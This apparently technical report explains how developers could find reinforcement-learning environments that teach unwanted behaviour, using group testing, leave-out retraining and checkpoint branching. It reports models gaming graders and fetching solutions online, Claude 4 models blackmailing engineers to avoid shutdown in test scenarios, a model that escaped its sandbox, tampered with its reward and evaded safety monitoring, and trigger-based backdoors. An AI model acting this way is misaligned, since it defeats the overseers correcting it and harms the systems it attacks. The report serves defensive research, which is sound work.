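# Finding poisoned reinforcement-learning environments by group testing and leave-out retraining

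## Reinforcement-learning environments and the search for harmful ones

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks come in packages called environments, and a large training run mixes hundreds or thousands of them. Some are flawed, and a model may learn to cheat, or worse, from a handful of these. The developer then has to work out which ones are responsible. One possible method is a form of what statisticians call group testing, in which the developer retrains the model on chosen subsets of the environments, checks each time whether the bad behaviour appears, and uses the results to narrow the list.

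### How a training run works

Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe a task as a prompt that sets an objective and a grader that decides how far the model met it. The environment is the set of actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a code repository with a terminal or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Usage varies widely. One spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks, while many coding environments hold only one. This report uses "environment" to mean a family of tasks, the setting in which the model acts, and the rule that scores it.

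A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The grader (or verifier, when it checks the result mechanically, say by running software tests) turns the rollout into a number, the reward. Then comes the policy update. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a rule for choosing what to do next, and the update is a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Rollout i receives an advantage

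A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 16 rollouts attempt a programming task. Four trick the tests and earn a reward of 1, while twelve make honest attempts, fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each cheating rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each honest one about −0.6. The update therefore makes cheating more likely. If all 16 had cheated, every reward would equal the mean, the advantages would all be zero, and the task would have no effect on that step. Under this algorithm, a flawed environment therefore does its harm while the model cheats only some of the time, and does little once the model always cheats.

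A run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, often with the internal state of the optimiser that computes changes to them. Developers can restart training from any checkpoint they have kept. A starting number called the random seed controls the many random choices in a run, including which tasks come up and which words the model samples. Two runs on identical environments with different seeds produce somewhat different models.

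Developers usually train on many environments at once. NVIDIA trained the open model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) this way and found that the mixture gave stable gains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that used every available environment, with 16 rollouts per sample. The mixture can also change during training. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the sampler first picks an environment, favouring those where the model's reward is changing fastest, and then picks a task within it. Because each update combines everything in the batch, the final weights contain no separate record of each environment's contribution.

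### How many environments a run uses

Published counts of environments range from about twenty to more than ten thousand. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21. Zarov and colleagues trained on 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks in total, but the run sampled only 30,509 distinct tasks. *RLVE* (2025) introduced a suite of 400 environments with automatically checkable answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek synthesised 1,827 environments for the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports "thousands of environments" for general professional work alone, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 for software engineering, built from thousands of code repositories.

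These numbers count different things. Most of the gap between 147 and 10,000 probably comes from whether a developer counts each repository snapshot as an environment or counts thousands of tasks as one. Whoever runs a search can partly choose the unit. If one pipeline produced 500 coding environments, a flaw in the pipeline is likely to affect many of them, so it may make sense to treat all 500 as a single candidate at first. Around a thousand candidates is a reasonable pool size to assume.

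### Poisoned and defective environments

An environment is poisoned if somebody built it to instil a bad behaviour, and defective if a mistake has the same effect. *Bait* (2026) deals with deliberate poisoning, in which a user supplies an environment whose reward function favours harmful answers. The proposed defence adds openly harmful responses to each group of rollouts and compares their reward with the average reward of the model's own responses. A higher reward for the harmful responses suggests that the grader favours harm, and the defender then reverses the sign of the rewards. The check suits that attack well, but it would probably miss most defective environments, because their graders fail to detect a shortcut and do not score harmful text higher.

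Accidental flaws in environments are common. During their run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories and found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model. In one environment, which asked for an interpreter for WebAssembly (a low-level code format), a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. In another, which asked for a C compiler, an agent used an existing compiler to build a table of correct outputs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. After a repair, agents often found another way to cheat. When the team removed the solutions from one set of repositories, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the repository or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

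Screening environments before training helps but does not catch every flaw. Xiaomi ran a "hack agent" against its coding environments, repaired the flaws it exploited, and repeated this until the agent could find no more. Zarov and colleagues nevertheless found that the repository's main branch still contained the finished solution in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports frequent attempts at reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended), and its developers re-audit tasks whenever a new run uses them.

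Intent makes little difference to a search by retraining. The policy update depends on the rewards, regardless of who set them or why, and a retraining run tests only whether the behaviour appears when a given environment is in the mix. "Culprit" here means any environment that contributes to the unwanted behaviour, whether through sabotage or a bug. However, a saboteur who expects a search can spread the harm over many weak culprits or make them work only in combination, which bugs would do only by chance. A defective environment is not necessarily a culprit. If every attempt at a broken task scores zero, the task wastes compute but produces no policy update under GRPO.

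### Anthropic's April 2026 freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the problem inside a leading laboratory. In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and Anthropic attributed this behaviour to environments whose prompts did mention one. The company changed the environments and resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour.

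By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, since each automated flag needed a human decision. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the underlying software, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another run. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. (The later pause that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described for the magazine Fortune was a separate event. It followed security incidents reported in the summer.)

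Anthropic also states that environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". It bases this claim on its experience and on an experiment in which a model trained on 80 hackable environments behaved far worse than Anthropic's released models. The account does not break down the contribution by environment. Anthropic adds that it does not consider cheating in training the only cause of misalignment.

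The 10% figure does not measure the share of environments that cause harmful behaviour. Some flagged environments were merely broken. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags on some others, and some environments that deserved a flag never triggered an alarm. The true share responsible for any particular behaviour could be much smaller than 10%, but perhaps not for a broad tendency such as cheating on tests.

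### The search problem

Suppose a finished model shows an unwanted behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade it. The developer computes a behaviour score by measuring how often or how severely this happens on a fixed set of prompts. The suspect pool contains N environments, of which an unknown number k are culprits. The developer wants to identify all k culprits using one behaviour score from each trained model.

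A natural first step is to read the environments, which can reveal defects, but the reader has to guess at their effects. Mathematical attribution uses the training gradients (the directions of the weight changes) to estimate what the model learned from each piece of data. It takes little compute and would be ideal if it worked. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several such methods on a behaviour planted during reinforcement learning. On two of three seeds, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method. Retraining without a suspect environment measures its effect directly, but testing N suspects one at a time takes N runs.

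In 1943 the American economist Robert Dorfman considered a problem of the same form. The United States wanted to identify every army recruit with syphilis, but blood tests were expensive, and few recruits were infected. Dorfman proposed mixing samples from a group of recruits and testing the mixture. One negative test cleared the whole group, so only members of positive groups needed individual tests. Later procedures repeatedly split a positive group instead of testing each member.

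For environments, the equivalent of testing a mixture is a test run, which means retraining on a chosen subset of the suspects and then measuring the behaviour score. The test is positive if the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose there are 1,024 suspects with one culprit among them, and a trusted set of environments believed harmless. The first run trains on the trusted set plus 512 of the suspects. If the test is positive, the culprit is among those 512, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each run halves the list, so ten runs find the culprit. Doubling the pool would add only one more run, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of N. The argument that such a short search can succeed has six premises.

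1. The test is readable. Training with a culprit in the mix gives a clearly higher behaviour score than training without it. A behaviour too rare to measure, or one the model already had before reinforcement learning, would spoil the test.

2. The branch is faithful. To save compute, test runs usually start from a saved checkpoint, the fork point, and cover only part of the original training. The culprit has to have the same effect in the shortened run. If the fork point comes after the model has acquired the habit, every test may be positive.

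3. Culprits are few. If a tenth of the pool were culprits, about 88% of random groups of 20 would contain at least one, and practically every group of 500 would. A test whose answer is almost certainly positive tells the developer almost nothing.

4. Noise is manageable. Nautiyal's three seeds, under identical settings, ended with the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A search by halving acts on every answer, and a single wrong one can send it into the wrong half for good.

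5. Culprits act alone. Each culprit raises the score whatever else is in the mix. If two environments do harm only in combination, a split that separates them makes the behaviour vanish from both halves.

6. The runs are affordable. Ten is a small number of runs unless each costs a large part of the original training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize of around $2,400 in compute per task during reinforcement learning; at that rate ten runs over 1,000 tasks each would cost $24 million.

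A developer can spend more to make some of these premises hold better. Repeating runs reduces noise, and forking earlier makes the branch more faithful. But extra spending doesn't change how many harmful environments there are or whether they depend on one another.

### What direct evidence exists

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out this search on reinforcement-learning environments, though existing experiments each cover part of it.

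The closest experiment is by Nautiyal, who left out rollouts rather than environments. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". Ten worked examples introduced the association, and 1,000 steps of GRPO then strengthened it by giving a random half of the rollouts a bonus whenever they contained the string. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that produced the string by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing an equal number of random rollouts changed nothing on any seed. This is encouraging evidence that retraining can give a readable result. But there were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest effect amounts to three answers. On one seed the string still appeared on about 65% of prompts after the removal, because the worked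 examples had already taught it. Nautiyal also knew beforehand which rollouts to remove, so the experiment involved no search.

Retraining has been used in older forms of reinforcement learning to find which training data caused an agent's behaviour. *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, describes work by Deshmukh and colleagues that traced an agent's decisions to clusters of recorded experience by retraining without each cluster in turn. That agent learnt offline, from a fixed log, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning generates new rollouts as it changes. The method also needs a separate training run for each cluster, which pooling is meant to avoid.

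Branching also has a precedent. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) trained a model to operate software through its screen interface, saved the model and optimiser state at step 12, and ran four continuations to step 16. The continuations combined each of two versions of the environment with each of two rules for weighting episodes of different lengths. The measured effect of changing the environment differed by 18.30 points between the two rules. A test run that departs from the original training settings could therefore miss a harmful environment or flag a harmless one.

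*RLVE* trained models on nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments to study how useful skills grow with variety. Anthropic trained a model on 80 hackable environments, which is closer in purpose to a search for harmful ones. In Dorfman's terms, this was a positive test on a pool of 80, but monitors or reviewers had already identified every environment in the pool as hackable.

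## What a leave-out retraining run can show

Let U be the pool of N suspect environments and S any subset of U. Let f(S) be the behaviour score, averaged over random seeds, of models trained on S, with environments from the trusted set filling the rest of the mix. One test run gives a single noisy estimate of f(S). *Datamodels* (2022) used the same approach in supervised learning, treating a model's output on one test example as a function of the subset of data it was trained on.

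In reinforcement learning, f also covers an indirect effect. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each piece of training data changes the policy, which then generates different data. If one environment teaches a model to overwrite test files, the model will start trying this in other environments, and some of them may reward it. Retraining without the first environment removes both the direct and indirect effects, whereas gradient-based attribution has trouble tracking the indirect ones. The paper dismisses retraining because it takes too much compute, but it is considering attribution to individual training records, which far outnumber environments.

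### Necessity and sufficiency

A leave-in test on a set A measures f(A). A leave-out test that removes a set R from the suspects U measures f(U \ R), where U \ R is the set of suspects that remain. Leaving out R is therefore the same run as leaving in every other suspect. If a developer removes 24 suspects from a pool of 1,024, the run is a group test of the other 1,000, though it is easy to mistake it for a test of the 24.

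A negative leave-out test shows that R was necessary, because the behaviour does not appear without it. A positive leave-in test shows that A is sufficient, at least when combined with the trusted set. Assume for now that culprits act alone, so that f(S) exceeds the threshold whenever S contains at least one of them (joint causes are covered later). A negative leave-out test then means that R contains every culprit in the pool. A positive leave-out test means only that some culprit lies outside R, and R may still contain many others.

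Suppose that, of eight environments A to H, only C and F teach the behaviour, and either is sufficient alone. If the developer retrains the model eight times, leaving out a different environment each time, the behaviour will appear in every run because C or F is always still present. A developer who takes "removing it changed nothing" to mean "it is harmless" will then clear all eight environments, including C and F.

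Leave-in tests on groups do find the culprits, here with two leave-out tests as checks:

| Run | Suspects in the mix | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | positive | at least one culprit among these four |
| 2 | A, B | negative | A and B are harmless, so C or D is a culprit |
| 3 | C | positive | C is a culprit |
| 4 | all except C | positive | there is another culprit |
| 5 | D, E | negative | D and E are harmless |
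| 6 | F | positive | F is a culprit |
| 7 | all except C and F | negative | no culprit remains |

Seven runs is only one fewer than testing each of the eight environments in its own leave-in run. But with 1,024 suspects and two culprits, the same procedure takes at most 22 runs: ten to find each culprit, and one after each to check whether any are left. Runs 4 and 7 also show that leave-out tests are most useful for checking whether the list of culprits is complete, by removing every environment identified so far.

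### How common redundancy is likely to be

The failure of single removals is well known in research on the value of training data. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves it for a simple model in which errors come only from kinds of example that the training set lacks. If the set holds at least two examples of every kind, removing any one example changes nothing, so every example has a leave-one-out value of zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with eight training points in clusters, where only the point that is alone in its cluster has a nonzero value. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this problem by adding the items in random order and averaging what each one contributes when it is added. C and F would each receive half the credit, since each comes before the other in half of all orders. Calculating the Shapley value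 this way requires the scores for many different subsets.

Anthropic's routine practice may have this problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigates a behavioural issue. In a very simple case, where it suspects a particular environment, it trains "with and without that environment". If the behaviour disappears when the environment is left out, this is good evidence that the environment was a cause. If the behaviour persists, the environment could still be one of several causes.

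GRPO probably makes redundancy more likely, because a flawed environment has little effect once the model always cheats in it. If the model learns to cheat from C early in the run, F may have little effect after that and will seem to contribute almost nothing. If C is removed, the model learns to cheat from F instead. This is an inference from the algorithm, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with pairs of environments.

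Direct evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed example answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The misalignment spread well beyond careers, affecting about 45% of the model's answers to a set of general questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on only a random 5% produced a slightly higher rate than the full set did. From the leave-out result alone, the removed 20% would seem hardly to matter, even though a quarter as many examples are enough to cause the misalignment.

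However, some examples had more influence than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% that a gradient-based method ranked as most influential, the rate fell to about 40%. When they removed the least influential 20%, it rose to almost 55%. This increase doesn't fit the simple assumption that removing suspects never raises the score. Some bad examples apparently dilute the effect of worse ones. Environments may do the same, in which case a mildly harmful environment could look beneficial in a leave-out test.

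### Replacing what is left out

Suppose the developer removes 512 of 1,024 environments without replacing them. If the number of training steps stays the same, the model trains on each remaining environment twice as often, including any that are poisoned. If the developer halves the number of steps, the model trains on each remaining environment as often as in the original run, but it gets half the training overall, so a habit that forms slowly may never appear.

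The bad-advice experiments show how much training length can matter. A random 1% of the data did not produce substantial misalignment. But 1% is 59 examples, which at 16 per batch is about four updates, all of them inside the ten-step warm-up during which the learning rate was still rising. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1% brought back most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% brought back very little. A leave-in test that is too short can therefore clear a real culprit. (For removals of 20%, keeping the number of steps constant made almost no difference.)

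Removing environments also changes what the model can do. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared a model trained only on mechanically checkable reasoning tasks with one trained on a mixture that included general tasks. The two scored similarly on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark (86.8 and 87.8), but on Arena-Hard, a test of general ability, the reasoning-only model scored 71.5 and the other scored 84.8. A developer who removed most of the coding environments might see less tampering with tests only because the model had become worse at finding and editing the test files.

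Replacing the removed environments with trusted ones addresses all of these problems, provided that the replacements are similar in type, length and difficulty, such as coding tasks for coding tasks. The run then keeps its length and its balance of tasks, and each remaining suspect environment keeps its original share of the training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did something close to this with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They removed documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, and replaced them with repeat draws from the remaining documents. A model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios when trained on the original text and in 31% when trained on the filtered text. Because the amount of text was the same, a shorter training run cannot explain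 the drop. Drawing replacements from the remaining documents is reasonable for web text, but in a search for poisoned environments the same method would give extra weight to the environments still under suspicion, so the replacements have to come from the trusted set.

But harmless environments may themselves reduce the behaviour being tested. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the text, the misaligned share fell from 45% to 9%, a much larger drop than filtering had produced. Anthropic likewise found evidence that environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking. A trusted set with many such environments could suppress the behaviour while the environments causing it were still in the mix, and the test would wrongly identify those as harmless.

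A placebo run is useful because even a well-matched replacement changes something. The developer removes the same number of environments as in the leave-out run, chosen either at random or because they are believed harmless, and fills the gap in the same way. Any change that follows comes from disturbing the mix. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) used random deletions of equal size as a placebo for image-generating models, and found that deleting the examples its method had singled out changed the retrained models more, and more consistently, than the random deletions did.

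Leave-out results can be misleading without a placebo. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model that gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Removing the 6,000 documents that a gradient-based method ranked as most responsible lowered the rate to 12.15%, but removing 6,000 at random lowered it nearly as much, to 13.94%. Removing exactly the 6,000 bad examples lowered it to zero. The random set was an imperfect placebo because 3,019 of its documents were bad. This problem is smaller when poisoned environments are rare. If a pool of 1,000 contains two, a random set of 20 will include neither about 96% of the time.

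### Behaviours that the test prompts do not bring out

f(S) depends on the prompts that measure it. Somebody who poisons an environment may teach a model to misbehave only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the standard formal description, in which a poisoned policy acts almost exactly like a clean one on inputs without the trigger and switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour on inputs with it. If the developer's prompts lack the trigger, f(S) is about the same for every S. Every test is negative, including the one with all the suspects in the mix, and no number of extra runs will help.

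Such a model is not hard to make. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one that cheats on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, but behaves normally when there is no hint. A behaviour score computed on questions without hints would miss the cheating.

Habits that nobody planted can also depend heavily on context. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) tells how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Responses written in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblins, which works out at nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. Prompts with that personality switched on would have given a strong signal from a small sample, and ordinary prompts a faint one. (OpenAI found the cause without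 retraining. It compared outputs to the same task with and without the creature words, and saw that the reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour the former in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.)

A search by retraining is therefore much better suited to explaining behaviour that someone has already seen and can provoke again than to discovering whether a model has a hidden backdoor. Someone who has caught the model misbehaving has at least one prompt that triggers the misbehaviour, and should build the test set around it before starting any runs.

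### The two control runs

Two control runs should come before the search. One trains on all the suspect environments and measures f(U). The other replaces them all with trusted environments and measures f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The search can go ahead if f(U) is clearly high and f(∅) is clearly low, and the threshold for a positive test should lie between them. In the results for filtered pretraining text, the score was 45% with all the suspect documents included and 31% with them removed, so a threshold of 20% would have made every test positive and one of 50% would have made every test negative. Both controls should be repeated with different seeds, since a threshold based on one unlucky seed would distort every later test result.

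If both scores are low, either the prompts fail to bring out the behaviour or the retraining has failed to reproduce it. If both are high, the cause lies outside the suspect pool, perhaps in the trusted set, an earlier stage of training, or something common to all the runs, such as the algorithm. Repeatedly halving the suspect list would then give a positive result each time and end by wrongly identifying an environment as the cause.

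Agentic misalignment in the Claude 4 models seems to be such a case. In fictional scenarios, some of these models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had generalised from other training, such as capabilities training, or safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of the relevant safety data was ordinary chat without tool use, and in an unfamiliar agentic setting the model apparently continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI.

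Part of their evidence is that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that such training can reduce blackmail, but not that its absence caused the blackmail. Misalignment was also present before reinforcement learning began and fell during it, even in the baseline run, which used none of these documents. This result matters more for a search over environments, because an environment can't have introduced a behaviour that the model already had.

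This only partly clears the environments. Kutasov and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on a small model, with a subset of environments aimed at harmlessness, chosen as the most likely to reduce misalignment. Those runs are therefore poor evidence about the capability environments in the second explanation. An all-suspects-out control for Claude 4 would have meant repeating its production run with the capability environments replaced, and the post does not describe such a run.

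Other evidence points to earlier training stages. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, though the team warns against extending this to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Rosser and Lee studied seven broad habits that appear when a base model becomes an assistant, such as presenting both sides of a question. Removing the tenth of the documents most closely linked to a habit generally reduced the habit no more than removing a random tenth, with refusal of harmful requests the main exception. Yet training on coding problems alone brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model already had them and that almost any assistant-style training elicits them. In a search over environments, such a habit would still appear in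 the all-suspects-out control, because the trusted set would elicit it too.

Earlier reinforcement learning can also leave traces in the starting model. In the goblin case, OpenAI describes a loop in which highly rewarded outputs became fine-tuning data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Replacing every environment in that model's run might well have left some of the habit in place, because the environment that first caused it would have been from a previous generation and outside the suspect pool.

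### Anthropic's 80 environments as a leave-in test

Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments, also described in its research post *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, is the closest a leading laboratory has come to a large leave-in test. Anthropic took the environments from its real training work and trained a model from its large Opus class on all 80. It then tested the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the computer systems. Some of these scenarios were based on recent security incidents.

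The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal and third-party systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a checkpoint from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree, and the earlier checkpoint carried out no unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader and misbehaviour would earn no reward, so a behaviour score based on ordinary alignment questions could have given a negative result in this test.

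This is strong evidence that the 80 environments together are enough to turn a model that does not attack outside systems into one that does. The comparison is slightly flawed because the earlier checkpoint had received less reinforcement learning overall, and there was no control copy of that checkpoint trained for equally long on 80 sound environments. Anthropic's public models partly serve as a control, since they went through a great deal of reinforcement learning without coming to attack outside systems, but they differ from the test model in other ways, including their alignment training.

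The experiment does not show that flawed environments are necessary for this behavior. Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the real incidents of the summer, and a leave-out test of that idea would retrain a production model with its flawed environments replaced and check whether the same recklessness decreased. The experiment also does not show which of the 80 environments caused the attacks. Anthropic describes one model trained on all 80 and none trained on a subset, so three environments could be responsible, or sixty. The natural next step would be to split the 80 into two sets of 40 and train a separate model on each. If both models carried out attacks, each set would be sufficient on its own, and removing any one environment from the 80 would probably change very little.

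## Branching test runs from an earlier checkpoint

A test run can start from a saved checkpoint instead of repeating all of training. If a model began tampering with tests three-quarters of the way through training, the developer can load a checkpoint from shortly before then, change the environments and retrain from that point. Each test run then takes much less compute, but branching also changes what the run measures, because every branch starts with whatever the model had learned before the checkpoint.

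### How to make a branch

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, built a system in which AI agents supervise a reinforcement-learning run and can restart it from a checkpoint with a changed recipe. They describe the state of a run by its weights θ, its runtime state z (the optimiser, the trainer, the rollouts and the position in the data) and its configuration c. Restarting from checkpoint b with a change δ gives the state

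(θ_b, z_b, c ⊕ δ),

where c ⊕ δ is the configuration with the change made. In a search for culprits, δ should alter the environment mix and nothing else. The developer would proceed as follows.

1. Load the weights saved at the fork point.
2. Restore the runtime state, which includes the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the learning-rate schedule (the planned size of each update), the place in the sequence of tasks and the state of the random-number generators.
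3. Take the chosen suspects out of the mix and fill their places from the trusted set.
4. Train for a fixed number of steps, the same for every branch. If the original run changed its learning rate or another setting after the fork point, make the same change at the same step.
5. Compute the behaviour score on the same prompts for every branch.

Restoring a checkpoint incompletely can spoil the comparison. After an interruption, the training run in *Daedalus-150M* (2026) resumed with its data position reset, so the last 4.8 billion tokens came from a fresh pass over the corpus. A branch with the same fault would repeat tasks the model had already practised, in addition to the intended change in the mix.

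A search should also discard unfinished rollouts when it starts a branch, as the training code in *PAST* (2026) does whenever it resumes. Many systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, so the trainer often learns from slightly old rollouts. *RLAX* (2025), a training system for Google's TPU chips, typically accepts rollouts up to 32 steps old. If a branch kept the queue from the original run, it could go on learning from the removed environments for dozens of steps.

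A later fork saves more training steps. If the original run lasted 1,000 steps and the fork is at step 700, each branch takes 300 steps, so ten branches take 3,000 steps instead of the 10,000 needed for ten full runs.

Let f_b(S) be the average behaviour score of models trained on the full mix up to step b, then on only the suspects in S and the trusted set. Retraining from the start of reinforcement learning measures f_0(S), which is the f(S) of the previous section. A branch measures only the effect of the environments after step b, given what the model had already learned. *ForkGRPO* (2026) limits its comparisons of training methods in the same way. Each variant reloads the same checkpoint and trains for ten more updates, and the paper claims only to compare incremental effects from a common starting policy.

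### Persistence and cause

Suppose training in environment C leads a model to overwrite test files by step 400. The developer branches a test run from step 600, trains it without C, and finds that the behaviour score stays high. This shows that the behaviour persists without C, but does not rule out C as the cause. If the branch starts after the model has learned the behaviour, removing an environment tests only whether the behaviour needs that environment to continue.

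A late fork can also lead the developer to the wrong environment. Suppose that C taught the habit, that F has a milder form of the same flaw and keeps rewarding it, and that the sound environments slowly train it away. Removing F after step 600 might make the habit fade, while removing C might change little. The test would correctly show that F sustains the habit, but if the developer then repaired only F, C would teach the habit again in the next full run.

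How long a learned effect lasts seems to depend heavily on the training that follows. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made an unusually exact branch of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They started from the released checkpoint and optimiser state at the beginning of its mid-training (a late stage of learning from text), then trained on the official data in the official order, but replaced 0.2% of the chunks with chosen documents. The developer's own run served as the unchanged branch. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates made the model more likely to produce their text, but at most 21% of the peak effect remained by the end of the stage. Much less was lost in later training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after both models went through the official fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

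Those figures are for memory of documents, which the later training did not reward. A habit such as cheating could last longer, because any environment with a similar flaw would keep reinforcing it.

Forking very early avoids the persistence problem but saves little compute. It also makes the outcome depend more on chance, since the behaviour has to emerge again in each branch.

### Finding the onset

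The developer therefore wants to fork late, but before the behaviour appears. The developer can find the onset, the step at which the score rises, without any retraining by running the test prompts on the saved checkpoints.

Researchers have defined "onset" in several ways. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheat. That is too late for choosing a fork, because a model that cheats in 30% of its rollouts has already learned how. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a more careful procedure. They trained a model with an AI judge that gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as the model praising its own answer. They tracked the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers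 that contained the feature. After smoothing both curves, they found the first step at which both passed their thresholds, and repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds to get an interval. For self-praise on one dataset, the interval ran from step 478 to 492, but for a formatting habit it ran from 301 to 443. The fork should come before the start of the interval, with some margin.

If there are many checkpoints, the developer can use binary search to find where a behaviour first appears. With 64 checkpoints, six evaluations are enough, provided that the behaviour persists once it has appeared. Some behaviours fade during training. For example, Anthropic measured biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is already doing) in Claude Opus 5 at three stages of reinforcement learning. The mean score fell from about 4.4 early in the run to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late,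 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Scoring every checkpoint would reveal such a decline, and evaluation usually takes far less compute than training. A behaviour that is already strong at the first checkpoint probably came from an earlier stage of training.

The onset alone does not identify the environment responsible. When every environment is in the mix throughout, all of them contribute to training both before and after the onset. Even when environments are added at different times, the cause may not be what the model trained on just before the change, because the effect can be delayed. In the experiments with the biased judge, the bonus was present throughout, but the onset came anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in six of the eight settings, and in the other two the model never learned to exploit the bonus. The onset tended to come later when the rewarded feature seldom occurred in good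 answers. An environment added at step 100 could therefore cause a change at step 500. An environment added only after the onset cannot have started the behaviour, though it may have strengthened it.

### Confirming that the branch works

Before removing anything, the developer should check that an unchanged branch reproduces the behaviour. RLAX saves the random-number state and its progress through the prompts, so that a resumed run selects the same prompts and follows the original course. An unchanged branch restored this way should replay the original run, which confirms that nothing was lost in saving and loading. The developer also needs unchanged branches with new seeds, to test whether the behaviour appears again under other random choices.

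Those branches will probably not show the behaviour at the same step. Deng and colleagues collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, including ten runs with different seeds for each of eight recipes. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was about 24%. For an onset near step 400, that is almost 100 steps. (Their simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11%.) A branch that ends just after the original onset would miss the behaviour on many seeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) handles this by training long enough for any cheating to develop fully, then measuring the share of seeds on which it occurred.

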